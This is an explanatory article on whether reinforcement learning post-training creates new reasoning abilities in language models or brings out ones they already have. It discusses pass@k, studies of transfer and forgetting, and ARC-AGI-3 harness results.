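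On this view, much of the credit belongs to the stages that bring the model close enough. Millidge discussed the subject again in September with Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张's summary in the Chinese news report *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge estimated that mid-training on synthetic reasoning already takes a model about 80 percent of the way to its final version. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, added that the success rate on a single task can jump from 0.5 percent to 90 percent during reinforcement learning. Averaged over dozens of tasks, such jumps look like steady progress, which may be why smooth curves fit the results so well.

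## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero about five times as accurate as its base model on AIME, with one attempt per question. Either the training taught the model to solve problems that the base model could not, or it made the model reliable on problems that the base model could already solve occasionally.

A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, including the correct solution to any problem, so "could not solve" needs a definition. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) therefore consider what a model can produce with a practical amount of sampling and search. They call it *elicitation* when training makes behaviour within that range more likely, and *creation* when training extends the range. The boundary depends on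 how much sampling and search is practical. For example, a solution that turns up once in 10,000 attempts is outside the range if only 100 attempts are practical.

A large jump in accuracy doesn't show whether reinforcement learning added an ability or brought out an existing one. In the RLHF formula for the optimal policy, a reward advantage of 1 with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An answer that the starting model gives once in 22,000 attempts would then appear about half the time.

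### Counting attempts

Researchers usually test for new abilities with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem in a test. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90 percent chance of solving each of four fifths of the problems and no chance of solving the rest.

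| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% |

The trained model does far better than the base model with one attempt per problem, but the base model does better with 32. Training made most of the problems easy for the model but took away its ability to solve a fifth of them.

To estimate pass@k, researchers make $n$ attempts at each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of $k$ attempts would include a success:

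$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct attempt. The other 64 contain at least one, so pass@3 is 64/120, or 53 percent.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k when $k$ is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64 percent of the time. Pass@k is also a poor measure of usefulness, because someone with 100 different answers and no way to check them is hardly better off than someone with one.

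### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and were allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test when given more attempts. On Minerva, one of these tests, the base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The pattern was much the same for programming and image questions.

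In one run, the researchers trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model with GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy with one attempt nearly tripled, while the number of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by about 43.

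Guessing probably doesn't explain the base models' results. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had written at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions from a set of school mathematics problems, and for five of six from AIME. Programs that have to pass a set of tests are even harder to guess, and the base models caught up on programming tasks too.

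The two models also solved mostly the same problems. Of 30 AIME questions, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR helps a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but does not give it new ways of reasoning. They suggest that training keeps the model close to what it already does because it practises only on text it writes itself, and most text unlike its usual output is nonsense that earns no reward. The trained model's answers also vary less. Raising the randomness of its sampling to match the base model's recovered only part of the lost coverage.

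Distillation had a different effect. A 7-billion-weight model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts tested.

The evidence that base models catch up is strong for the models in the study, but the evidence that training narrows a model's range is more mixed. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms on the same 821 problems, and three of them raised pass@256 very slightly above the base model's. The run in the table was also short, at 450 steps compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, and the researchers leave open whether much more training would change the outcome. The ProRL study (2025) reported that prolonged training did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

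Experiments that stop at a small $k$ can't show whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights kept a clear lead over their base models, and presents this as a sign of new reasoning abilities. But the tests went only up to 16 attempts, and in the invented example the trained model would still lead by 80 to 56 percent at that point.

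### Rewards drawn at random

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing behaviour, even a poor reward might bring it out. Shao, Li and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen models improved on mathematics tests when the rewards were random or wrong. Other model families did not show the same gains. The training also made Qwen reason in computer code more often, something it already did before the reinforcement learning.

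Clay and colleagues looked for the reason by training two models with random rewards between 0 and 1, on either a narrow set of 100 mathematics questions or a broad set of 10,000 varied prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with the narrow set, but with the broad set it gained almost nothing on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

Olmo 3 got worse after training on either set. The narrow set lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 86 to about 32 percent, but its general knowledge score only from about 65 to 62 percent. After training on the broad set, all its scores collapsed.

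Clay and colleagues attribute this to each model's existing tendencies. On a narrow set of questions, the answers a model already gives most often collect the most random rewards, so the model converges on them. This helps if those answers are usually right, as they were for Qwen. On a broad set, random rewards reinforce every kind of response and gradually erase what the model has learned.

The explanation fits the results but is incomplete. If the algorithm subtracts the average reward, as GRPO does, a random reward raises an answer's probability as often as it lowers it. The drift towards answers the model already gives most often must then come from chance or from another part of the algorithm, such as clipping. Whatever the mechanism, a higher score for a Qwen model doesn't show that it learned anything from the reward, unless the researchers also tried a random reward or a different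 family of models.

### Combining known skills

The best evidence that reinforcement learning adds abilities comes from experiments that control what the model has learned beforehand. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes one by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who first trained a model to apply single functions, such as $f$ and $g$, without showing it the combination $f(g(x))$. The model then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning, and the skill carried over to new settings.

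The functions change strings of letters. For example, suppose $g$ doubles the last letter and $f$ reverses the string. Then $g$ turns "cat" into "catt", and $f(g(x))$ gives "ttac". To do the combined task, a model that knows both functions needs only the habit of applying one to the result of the other.

Whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills seems to depend on what the model practises. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised mathematical skills separately and often reached more than 69 percent accuracy on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that practising single skills may not be enough to learn to combine them, while practising combined tasks also improves the single skills.

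Training on short combinations of problems can help models solve longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, then tested models on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69 percent after training on pairs, compared with 40 percent after training on ordinary problems. For models with 30 billion weights, the scores were 78 and 58 percent.

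Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar in a game where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than in training and use arrangements it had not practised. It learned balanced expressions such as $(3+5) \times (9-2)$ before deeply nested ones such as $3+(5 \times (9-2))$, and it remained unreliable on expressions with most of their steps nested on the right.

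But the model may need to see some combinations first. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a similar experiment with chains of algebra problems. When the earlier SFT included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. When the earlier SFT included only single problems, reinforcement learning did not help, although the model could do each part. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with the result of Yuan and colleagues.

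### A proof about the worst case

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, used a simplified setting to work out how much reinforcement learning depends on the base model. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which is $N$ tokens long, and the vocabulary has $k$ tokens, so a random response is correct with probability $k^{-N}$. The reward is 1 if the whole response is correct and 0 otherwise.

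Suppose the base model gives the correct response to a prompt with probability $\alpha$. A version of policy gradient can then bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ with roughly

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

reward checks, leaving out logarithmic factors. The constant $\gamma$ measures how clearly the best possible weights would separate right tokens from wrong ones. If $\alpha$ falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the first term grows a hundredfold, which may still be affordable.

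The difficulty comes from prompts on which the base model does no better than chance. Suppose the model has at least a 1 percent chance of giving the correct response on 90 percent of prompts and does no better than chance on the other 10 percent. Training can reduce the average error to a little over 10 percent with relatively few checks. To get well below that, it must solve some of the remaining prompts, which in the worst case takes around $k^N$ checks. With the values from one of the paper's simulations, $N = 128$ and $k = 32$, this is about $10^{193}$ checks.

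Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no other algorithm that learns only from such rewards can avoid this barrier in the worst case. Better pretraining doesn't avoid it in general either. A base model pretrained on enough examples to avoid the barrier would already have a low error, leaving little for reinforcement learning to improve.

Rewards for partial progress remove the barrier. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries. Similarly, a reward that confirms each correct token reduces the worst case from about $k^N$ checks to about $Nk$, or 4,096 in the example. In the simulation, the base model's chance of giving the correct response was below one in a trillion for 4 of 32 kinds of prompt. Training improved the model on those four when it rewarded each token, but never when it gave only a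 single final reward.

How far this result applies to real models depends on its assumptions. The proof covers models in which only the last layer changes, whereas reinforcement learning usually changes all the layers. It also assumes one correct response per prompt, but a mathematics problem has a huge number of correct solutions with different wording, and the checker accepts any that end in the right number. Most importantly, the proof concerns the least favourable set of prompts. In practice, training on problems that a model sometimes solves may improve its performance on related problems that it has never solved.

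Results from real models so far don't show that partial credit creates abilities from nothing. When Clay and colleagues rewarded five intermediate steps on the AIME problem, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's success rate rose from 3.9 to 92.2 percent, compared with 10.2 percent when they rewarded only the final answer. But before this training, the model already had a 92 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. When the researchers first suppressed the answer until the model never gave it, neither kind of reward brought it back, though partial credit restored some of the intermediate steps.

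### Three starting points

Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the base model can already do, so there is no general answer. Her framework measures this in two ways. *Full-solution support* is how often the model produces a complete correct solution, estimated with pass@k at the largest practical $k$. *Primitive coverage* is how well the model carries out each necessary step when given everything else, and the score is that of the weakest step.

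| Starting point | Complete solutions | Single steps | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Sometimes | Reliable | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Composition-limited | Almost never | Reliable | Examples of combined steps, easier combinations, partial credit |
| Acquisition-limited | Almost never | Some missing | Mid-training, SFT or distillation |

If a model produces complete solutions but fails on the individual steps, Qu suspects the measurement is misleading. The model may be solving the problem another way, or it may have memorised the answer.

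She tested the framework on three small models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. The task has two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each problem requires two to four operations and includes both kinds. Qu gave the models different SFT and then the same 150 steps of GRPO, with a reward only if every intermediate result was correct. The table shows accuracy with one attempt, before and after reinforcement learning:

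| SFT | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6 → 45% | 55 → 98% | 5 → 31% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75 → 99% | 96 → 99% | 19 → 87% |
| F only, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17% | 0.1 → 23% | 0.5 → 40% |

All three models carried out F and G almost perfectly after learning them separately, but two of them could not learn to combine them by reinforcement learning alone. Adding a hundred combined examples was enough for them to learn this. In the first Qwen model, reinforcement learning then also raised pass@64 from 18 to 48 percent, so the model could solve problems that it had previously not solved in 64 attempts. This differs from the pattern that Yue and colleagues found.

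Qu traced Gemma's result in the second row to a few rare successes on the training problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model had solved 6 of those 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts. This was enough to start the learning, which then carried over to the test. The result looks like a new ability because the model had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Rare successes may also have started the learning in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, which could explain the conflict with *Select and Improve*.

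The last row fits the framework poorly, because those models failed almost every time when Qu asked for G alone, yet sometimes used it correctly within a sequence. Testing a step in isolation can therefore miss a skill the model has. Qu concedes that her experiments don't show that measuring single steps predicts anything that full-solution support doesn't. The tasks are also toy problems, and nobody knows how to divide a real proof or program into a definite list of steps.

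### Where to spend computing power

If Qu is right, developers should sample a few hundred attempts per problem from a base model before they pay for reinforcement learning, since sampling costs little compared with a training run. If the model occasionally succeeds, reinforcement learning is likely to make it reliable. If it never does, more rollouts would mostly waste money that is better spent on other data or easier problems.

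This gives mid-training a clearer purpose, which is to bring the model to the point where some rollouts succeed. A high score right after mid-training is a poor guide to whether the model has reached that point. Qu cites Kang and colleagues (2025), who found that models with higher scores after SFT sometimes ended up worse after reinforcement learning, and that pass@k at a large $k$ better predicted the final result. She also cites Gandhi and colleagues (2025), who found that models improved more under reinforcement learning if they already tended to check their work, backtrack and set intermediate goals. Continued pretraining on text rich in these habits helped models that lacked them.

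The order of the stages may matter too. Qu, Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished base models and found gains even when the models were allowed many attempts. When they applied SFT first, reinforcement learning mainly made the models more consistent.

Reinforcement learning that only amplifies existing abilities is still valuable. In the invented example, the base model needs 32 attempts to match what the trained model does in one or two, and someone has to check all 32. For a company that answers millions of requests, paying once for training is usually cheaper than paying for extra attempts on every request. If answers can't be checked automatically after release, the extra attempts may not help.

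### Beyond human data

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's later Go program, learned without human games and became stronger than any human player. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model has far more possible moves at each step than a Go program, so it needs pretraining on human text, and that pretraining limits what it tries.

Even if reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already has, the trained model could surpass its human sources. A base model can write solutions that aren't in its training data, so a correct solution it writes once in 1,000 attempts may be one that no person has ever written. Training would then need to make the model produce such solutions reliably.

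Since errors add up over long tasks, small gains in reliability can also produce what looks like a new ability. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time and can't recover from mistakes completes a 20-step task 12 percent of the time, which is frequent enough for reinforcement learning to work. It completes a 200-step task less than once in a billion attempts. If practice on short tasks raises its reliability to 99.9 percent per step, it completes the long task 82 percent of the time. By Li and Liu's definition, the improvement on each step is elicitation, but the improvement on the whole task is creation. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems that a base model could solve in one fairly short answer, where this effect would be hard to see.

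The argument assumes that the long task consists of steps the model already knows. Results are much worse on problems that need an approach the model has never used. *OMEGA* tested models on problems where the familiar method fails and a different strategy is needed. Reinforcement learning improved the models on the kind of problem they had practised, but in most cases their accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero.

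## How far trained skills carry over to other tasks

A system that needed separate training for every task would not be general, however well it performed each one. The case for reinforcement learning as a route to AGI therefore depends on *transfer*, meaning improvement on tasks the model did not train on. Researchers have tested transfer to tasks that differ from the training tasks to varying degrees, from a familiar game with one rule changed to games with no instructions.

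### The same task with a changed rule

Suppose a player has a king, a nine, a three and a two, and must combine all four numbers to make 24. If the king counts as 10, the player can add them: 10 + 9 + 3 + 2. If it counts as 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × 3 × 2. A model that has learned to do the arithmetic can handle either rule, but one that has memorised typical answers may keep treating the king as 10.

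Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used this game in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* to compare reinforcement learning with SFT on a Llama model with 11 billion weights. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a second task, following directions through city streets, the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to answer with relative ones such as "left". The researchers also changed the images, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities. Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation.

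| Change in the test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Type of direction, streets as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Type of direction, streets as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

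Reinforcement learning improved every score, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered them all. One score fell from 80.8 to 1.3 percent after SFT, which suggests that the model kept giving compass directions when the test required left and right.

The gains on the changed card values are small, though, and the model still fails to solve about 85 percent of the hands. Some of the transfer may come from how the researchers set up the training, in which a program checked each answer and let the model try again. With the same total computation, the score under the changed rule rose by 0.5 points when the model had one check per hand and by 6.0 points when it had ten.

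Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was still necessary, because without it the base model wrote long, rambling answers that the checker could not score, and every reinforcement learning run failed. Too much SFT was also harmful. Once a model had fitted the original rule too closely, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance on the changed rule. The choice of SFT examples may matter too. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering them to narrow the gap between the two methods in models that handle images.

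### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that did well at mathematics. Most had not improved much on other kinds of task. Gains transferred better in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained with supervised fine-tuning, but the models also differed in size, data and design.

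The researchers therefore trained one 14-billion-weight Qwen base model in both ways on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions. For reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on the final answer. Both methods raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 13 percent to over 50 percent, and both helped with hard science questions. In programming, reinforcement learning raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6 percent, while SFT lowered it to 21.9 percent. On a test of following instructions, the score stayed at about 70 percent after reinforcement learning and fell to 42 percent after SFT.

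One prompt asked for an email telling a boss that the writer was quitting. The researchers compared each trained model's answer with what the base model would have written. After reinforcement learning, 14 tokens had moved in the base model's ranking of likely next tokens. After SFT, 158 had, including many instances of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". The fine-tuned model had picked up the habit of deliberating from the mathematics solutions and applied it to a simple letter. (It also wrote more, which accounts for some of the difference.)

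### Two models, one set of problems

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that it is too simple to conclude from these results that reinforcement learning transfers and SFT does not. They trained the same Qwen base model and a 12-billion-weight Gemma model on Huan and colleagues' problems, with 200 steps of GRPO for each.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
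| AIME 2024, mathematics | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, hard science questions | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench, planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Science, mainly factual questions | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse, calling software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
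| CoQA, questions in a conversation | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

On five of these tests, one model improved while the other got worse. Qwen got better at planning and science but worse at using tools, and Gemma did the reverse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming further, but left its tool use and instruction following slightly worse than training on mathematics alone did.

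Qwen's trouble with tools came partly from failing to stop after a correct call. When asked for five facts about axolotls, the base model made a single correct call to the right tool. The trained model made the same call, then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, which the test marked as wrong.

The Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned, while the Qwen model came straight from pretraining, so some of Qwen's larger gains, such as the one on CoQA, may reflect learning to answer in the expected form. Differences in scoring also affect the earlier results. Huan and colleagues reported 10.7 on ACPBench for the same Qwen base model that scored 54.3 here. Their summary measure of transfer uses relative gains, so the rise from 10.7 to 65.4 counts as a gain of 511 percent. ACPBench alone accounts for about 87 percent of the relative gain that reinforcement learning made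 on their four reasoning tests outside mathematics.

Whether training improves or weakens another skill can even change between runs. Qwen's instruction following improved slightly in Huan and colleagues' run but fell by nearly seven points in this one, although both runs started from the same model and used the same problems.

Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen's scores to 63.0 percent on AIME 2024 and 56.1 percent on GPQA-Diamond, both well above its scores after reinforcement learning. But it lowered Qwen's scores on 10 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, and Gemma's on all 14.

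### Choosing among strategies

The researchers also drew 1,024 answers per problem to see how training changed coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once:

| Test and model | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| BoxNet, Qwen | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |
| BoxNet, Gemma | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |
| MATH500, Qwen | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
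| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, Gemma | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |

Training on mathematics increased both models' coverage on BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym puzzle collection. On mathematics itself, coverage fell in five of six comparisons. The AIME changes are much smaller than the BoxNet gains, and they are weak evidence because each contest year has only 30 questions. Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 comes from two questions, one that the base model had answered correctly three times in 1,024 attempts and one that it had answered correctly once.

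Cheng and colleagues explain both transfer and coverage with one mechanism. In their mathematical model, answering a problem has two stages. The language model first picks a strategy $z$, such as finding a formula or checking every case, and then carries it out. Training on a problem $x$ changes how often the model picks each strategy there, and part of this change carries over to another problem $x'$:

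$$\pi(z \mid x') \propto \pi_0(z \mid x') \left(\frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi_0(z \mid x)}\right)^{c}$$

Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities before and after training. The exponent $c$ measures how similar the two problems are for the model. With many training problems, each contributes a factor, and these factors multiply.

Suppose training raises the probability of looking for a formula from 0.5 to 0.9 on the training problem, and lowers that of checking every case from 0.5 to 0.1. Before this training, the model looked for a formula on a new problem 30 percent of the time and checked every case the other 70 percent. If $c = 1$, the new weights are $0.3 \times 1.8 = 0.54$ and $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$, so the model now looks for a formula 79 percent of the time. This is a large improvement if the new problem has a formula. If only checking every case works, the model's chance of picking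 the right strategy drops from 70 to 21 percent. If $c = 0$, training doesn't change how often the model uses each strategy on the new problem.

Coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts, depends mostly on problems that the model rarely solves. If the right strategy for a problem succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the model has a 10 percent chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. If training raises the success rate to one in 500, that chance becomes 87 percent, although accuracy with a single attempt barely changes. A drop from one in 500 to one in 10,000 would usually remove the problem from the model's coverage. Neither change requires a new strategy, so wider coverage alone doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning creates abilities.

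To check the idea on real answers, the researchers had another language model sort Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy. Qwen answered each question 16 times before training and 16 times after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three methods, while the trained model used only the one based on binary search, a fast way to search a sorted list.

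About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers. That is too few answers from the base model to show that such a strategy was new to the model.

The formula accounts for the mixed results well but is harder to use for prediction, because a developer would have to know which strategies each future task needs and how similar that task looks to the training problems. In practice, results outside the training subject are also harder to forecast. Curves fitted to the first 200 training steps gave good predictions of Qwen's later mathematics scores up to nearly twice the computation, but were less reliable for programming and planning.

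### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Even with these losses, reinforcement learning usually damages old skills less than SFT does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied why in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each method, they tried dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills. Old skills stayed nearly unchanged as the new one improved with reinforcement learning, while most gains from SFT came with losses elsewhere, especially in mathematics.

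The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. The researchers showed this in a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, where any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit. KL divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in that experiment and 71 percent in the language models. The size of the change to the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

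Suppose the model looks at a picture of a 4 and gives the label "4" a probability of 0.4, "8" a probability of 0.1, and the odd digits a combined 0.5. "4" and "8" both earn the reward, so reinforcement learning raises their probabilities together, for example to 0.784 and 0.196, leaving 0.02 for the odd digits. The KL divergence from the original model is then 1.27 nats. If the SFT examples happen to use "8" every time, the model may end at 0.97 for "8" and 0.01 for "4". Its error rate is the same, but the KL divergence is 2.86 nats.

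Reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its starting point than training on demonstrations does, because the model practises on its own answers. Training can only reinforce answers the model already produces, so among the many ways to succeed, the model tends towards those nearest to where it started. A demonstrator's way may be much further off. In the experiments, the model stayed close even without an explicit KL penalty.

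Training on failures, which reinforcement learning does and SFT does not, explains less of the difference in forgetting than the source of the answers does. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on science questions. Models forgot little when trained on their own answers, whether on both successes and failures or on successes alone. A model trained on other models' good and bad answers forgot about as much as one trained with ordinary SFT.

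SFT can cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning if its examples are close enough to the model's own behaviour. In the digit experiment, SFT on labels chosen to diverge as little as possible from the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and SFT on an RL-trained model's answers caused about the same amount. By the same reasoning, on-policy distillation should also cause little forgetting, because it trains the student on its own attempts.

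The researchers did not test the largest models, and they don't know why a shift on one task disturbs skills on another. Updating a model repeatedly after its release is also a harder test than one round of training.

### From short tasks to long ones

Developers can score short tasks cheaply and often, so training on them would be very useful if it prepared models for long tasks. The direct evidence on this comes mostly from small, artificial tasks. In the experiments with chained mathematics problems, the largest increase in length was from chains of two to chains of five, a factor of 2.5. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a 40-hour week would be an increase by a factor of 40.

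Practice on short tasks should make an agent more reliable at each step of a long one, because a file edit is much the same in both. But long tasks also require skills that short tasks hardly exercise, such as keeping track of earlier decisions, noticing that a plan made hours ago was wrong, and getting out of a dead end. These skills may carry over less readily, since practice on other tasks did not stop the K2-Horizon team's agent from getting stuck on slow programs.

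Training on short tasks can do harm if the model learns to stop early because of a tight length limit, as happened in *Budget Internalization*. Gains in reliability are a good reason to expect some carry-over to longer tasks, but these experiments provide little evidence of how far it extends.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. It consists of turn-based games with no stated rules or goals, so the player must experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5 percent.

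In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A *harness* is the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

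| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored higher in the second harness with reasoning switched off than in the first with maximum reasoning. OpenAI had already seen the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two settings, which keep the reasoning and condense the conversation.

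The size of the advance therefore depends on which scores one compares. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, is still very large.

There are arguments for both harnesses as the fairer test of Astra's ability. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. But the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test in one respect, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago as they play. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this way even after models could finish the games.

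In its notes, Astra recorded objects, coordinates and rules in its own compact shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of moves. It could hardly have memorised such a plan for a game it had not seen, so general skills of exploring and planning must have carried over to some extent.

The scores don't measure how much reinforcement learning contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together. It is also unclear how different the test was from Astra's training, since some of the games are public and practice on similar ones could help with the hidden ones. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that Astra is AGI. In ARC Prize's games, the same action always has the same effect and every level has a fixed goal, which is true of very little work outside the games.

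## The argument that this combination leads to AGI

Supporters of the current approach argue in several steps that combining pretraining with reinforcement learning should keep producing more general systems, though they disagree about the argument's final conclusion. They rarely base their case on a single test such as ARC-AGI-3.

### Three claims

Someone who says that this combination leads to AGI may be making any of three claims:

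- *Milestone*: later systems will build on it, even if they learn in a different way.
- *Sufficiency*: developers can reach AGI by scaling it up, without another fundamental idea.
- *Automation*: it will automate AI research, and that research will find whatever is missing.

The milestone claim requires the least to be true. The automation claim can be true even if the sufficiency claim is false, because a system that is very good at AI research might lack other abilities but still discover how to build them.

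Patel defended the milestone claim on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, after interviewing Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who thinks language models are the wrong path. Patel compared relying on imitation to burning fossil fuels, which will run out but did not lead civilisation into a dead end. He expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas.

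Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, claims most plainly that this combination is enough to reach AGI. In Kantrowitz's April 2026 interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said of text models that "it is going to go to AGI". He meant the whole GPT line, which also handles speech and images. He added that the path still required "further science and research". When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on this line, he answered "absolutely, yes".

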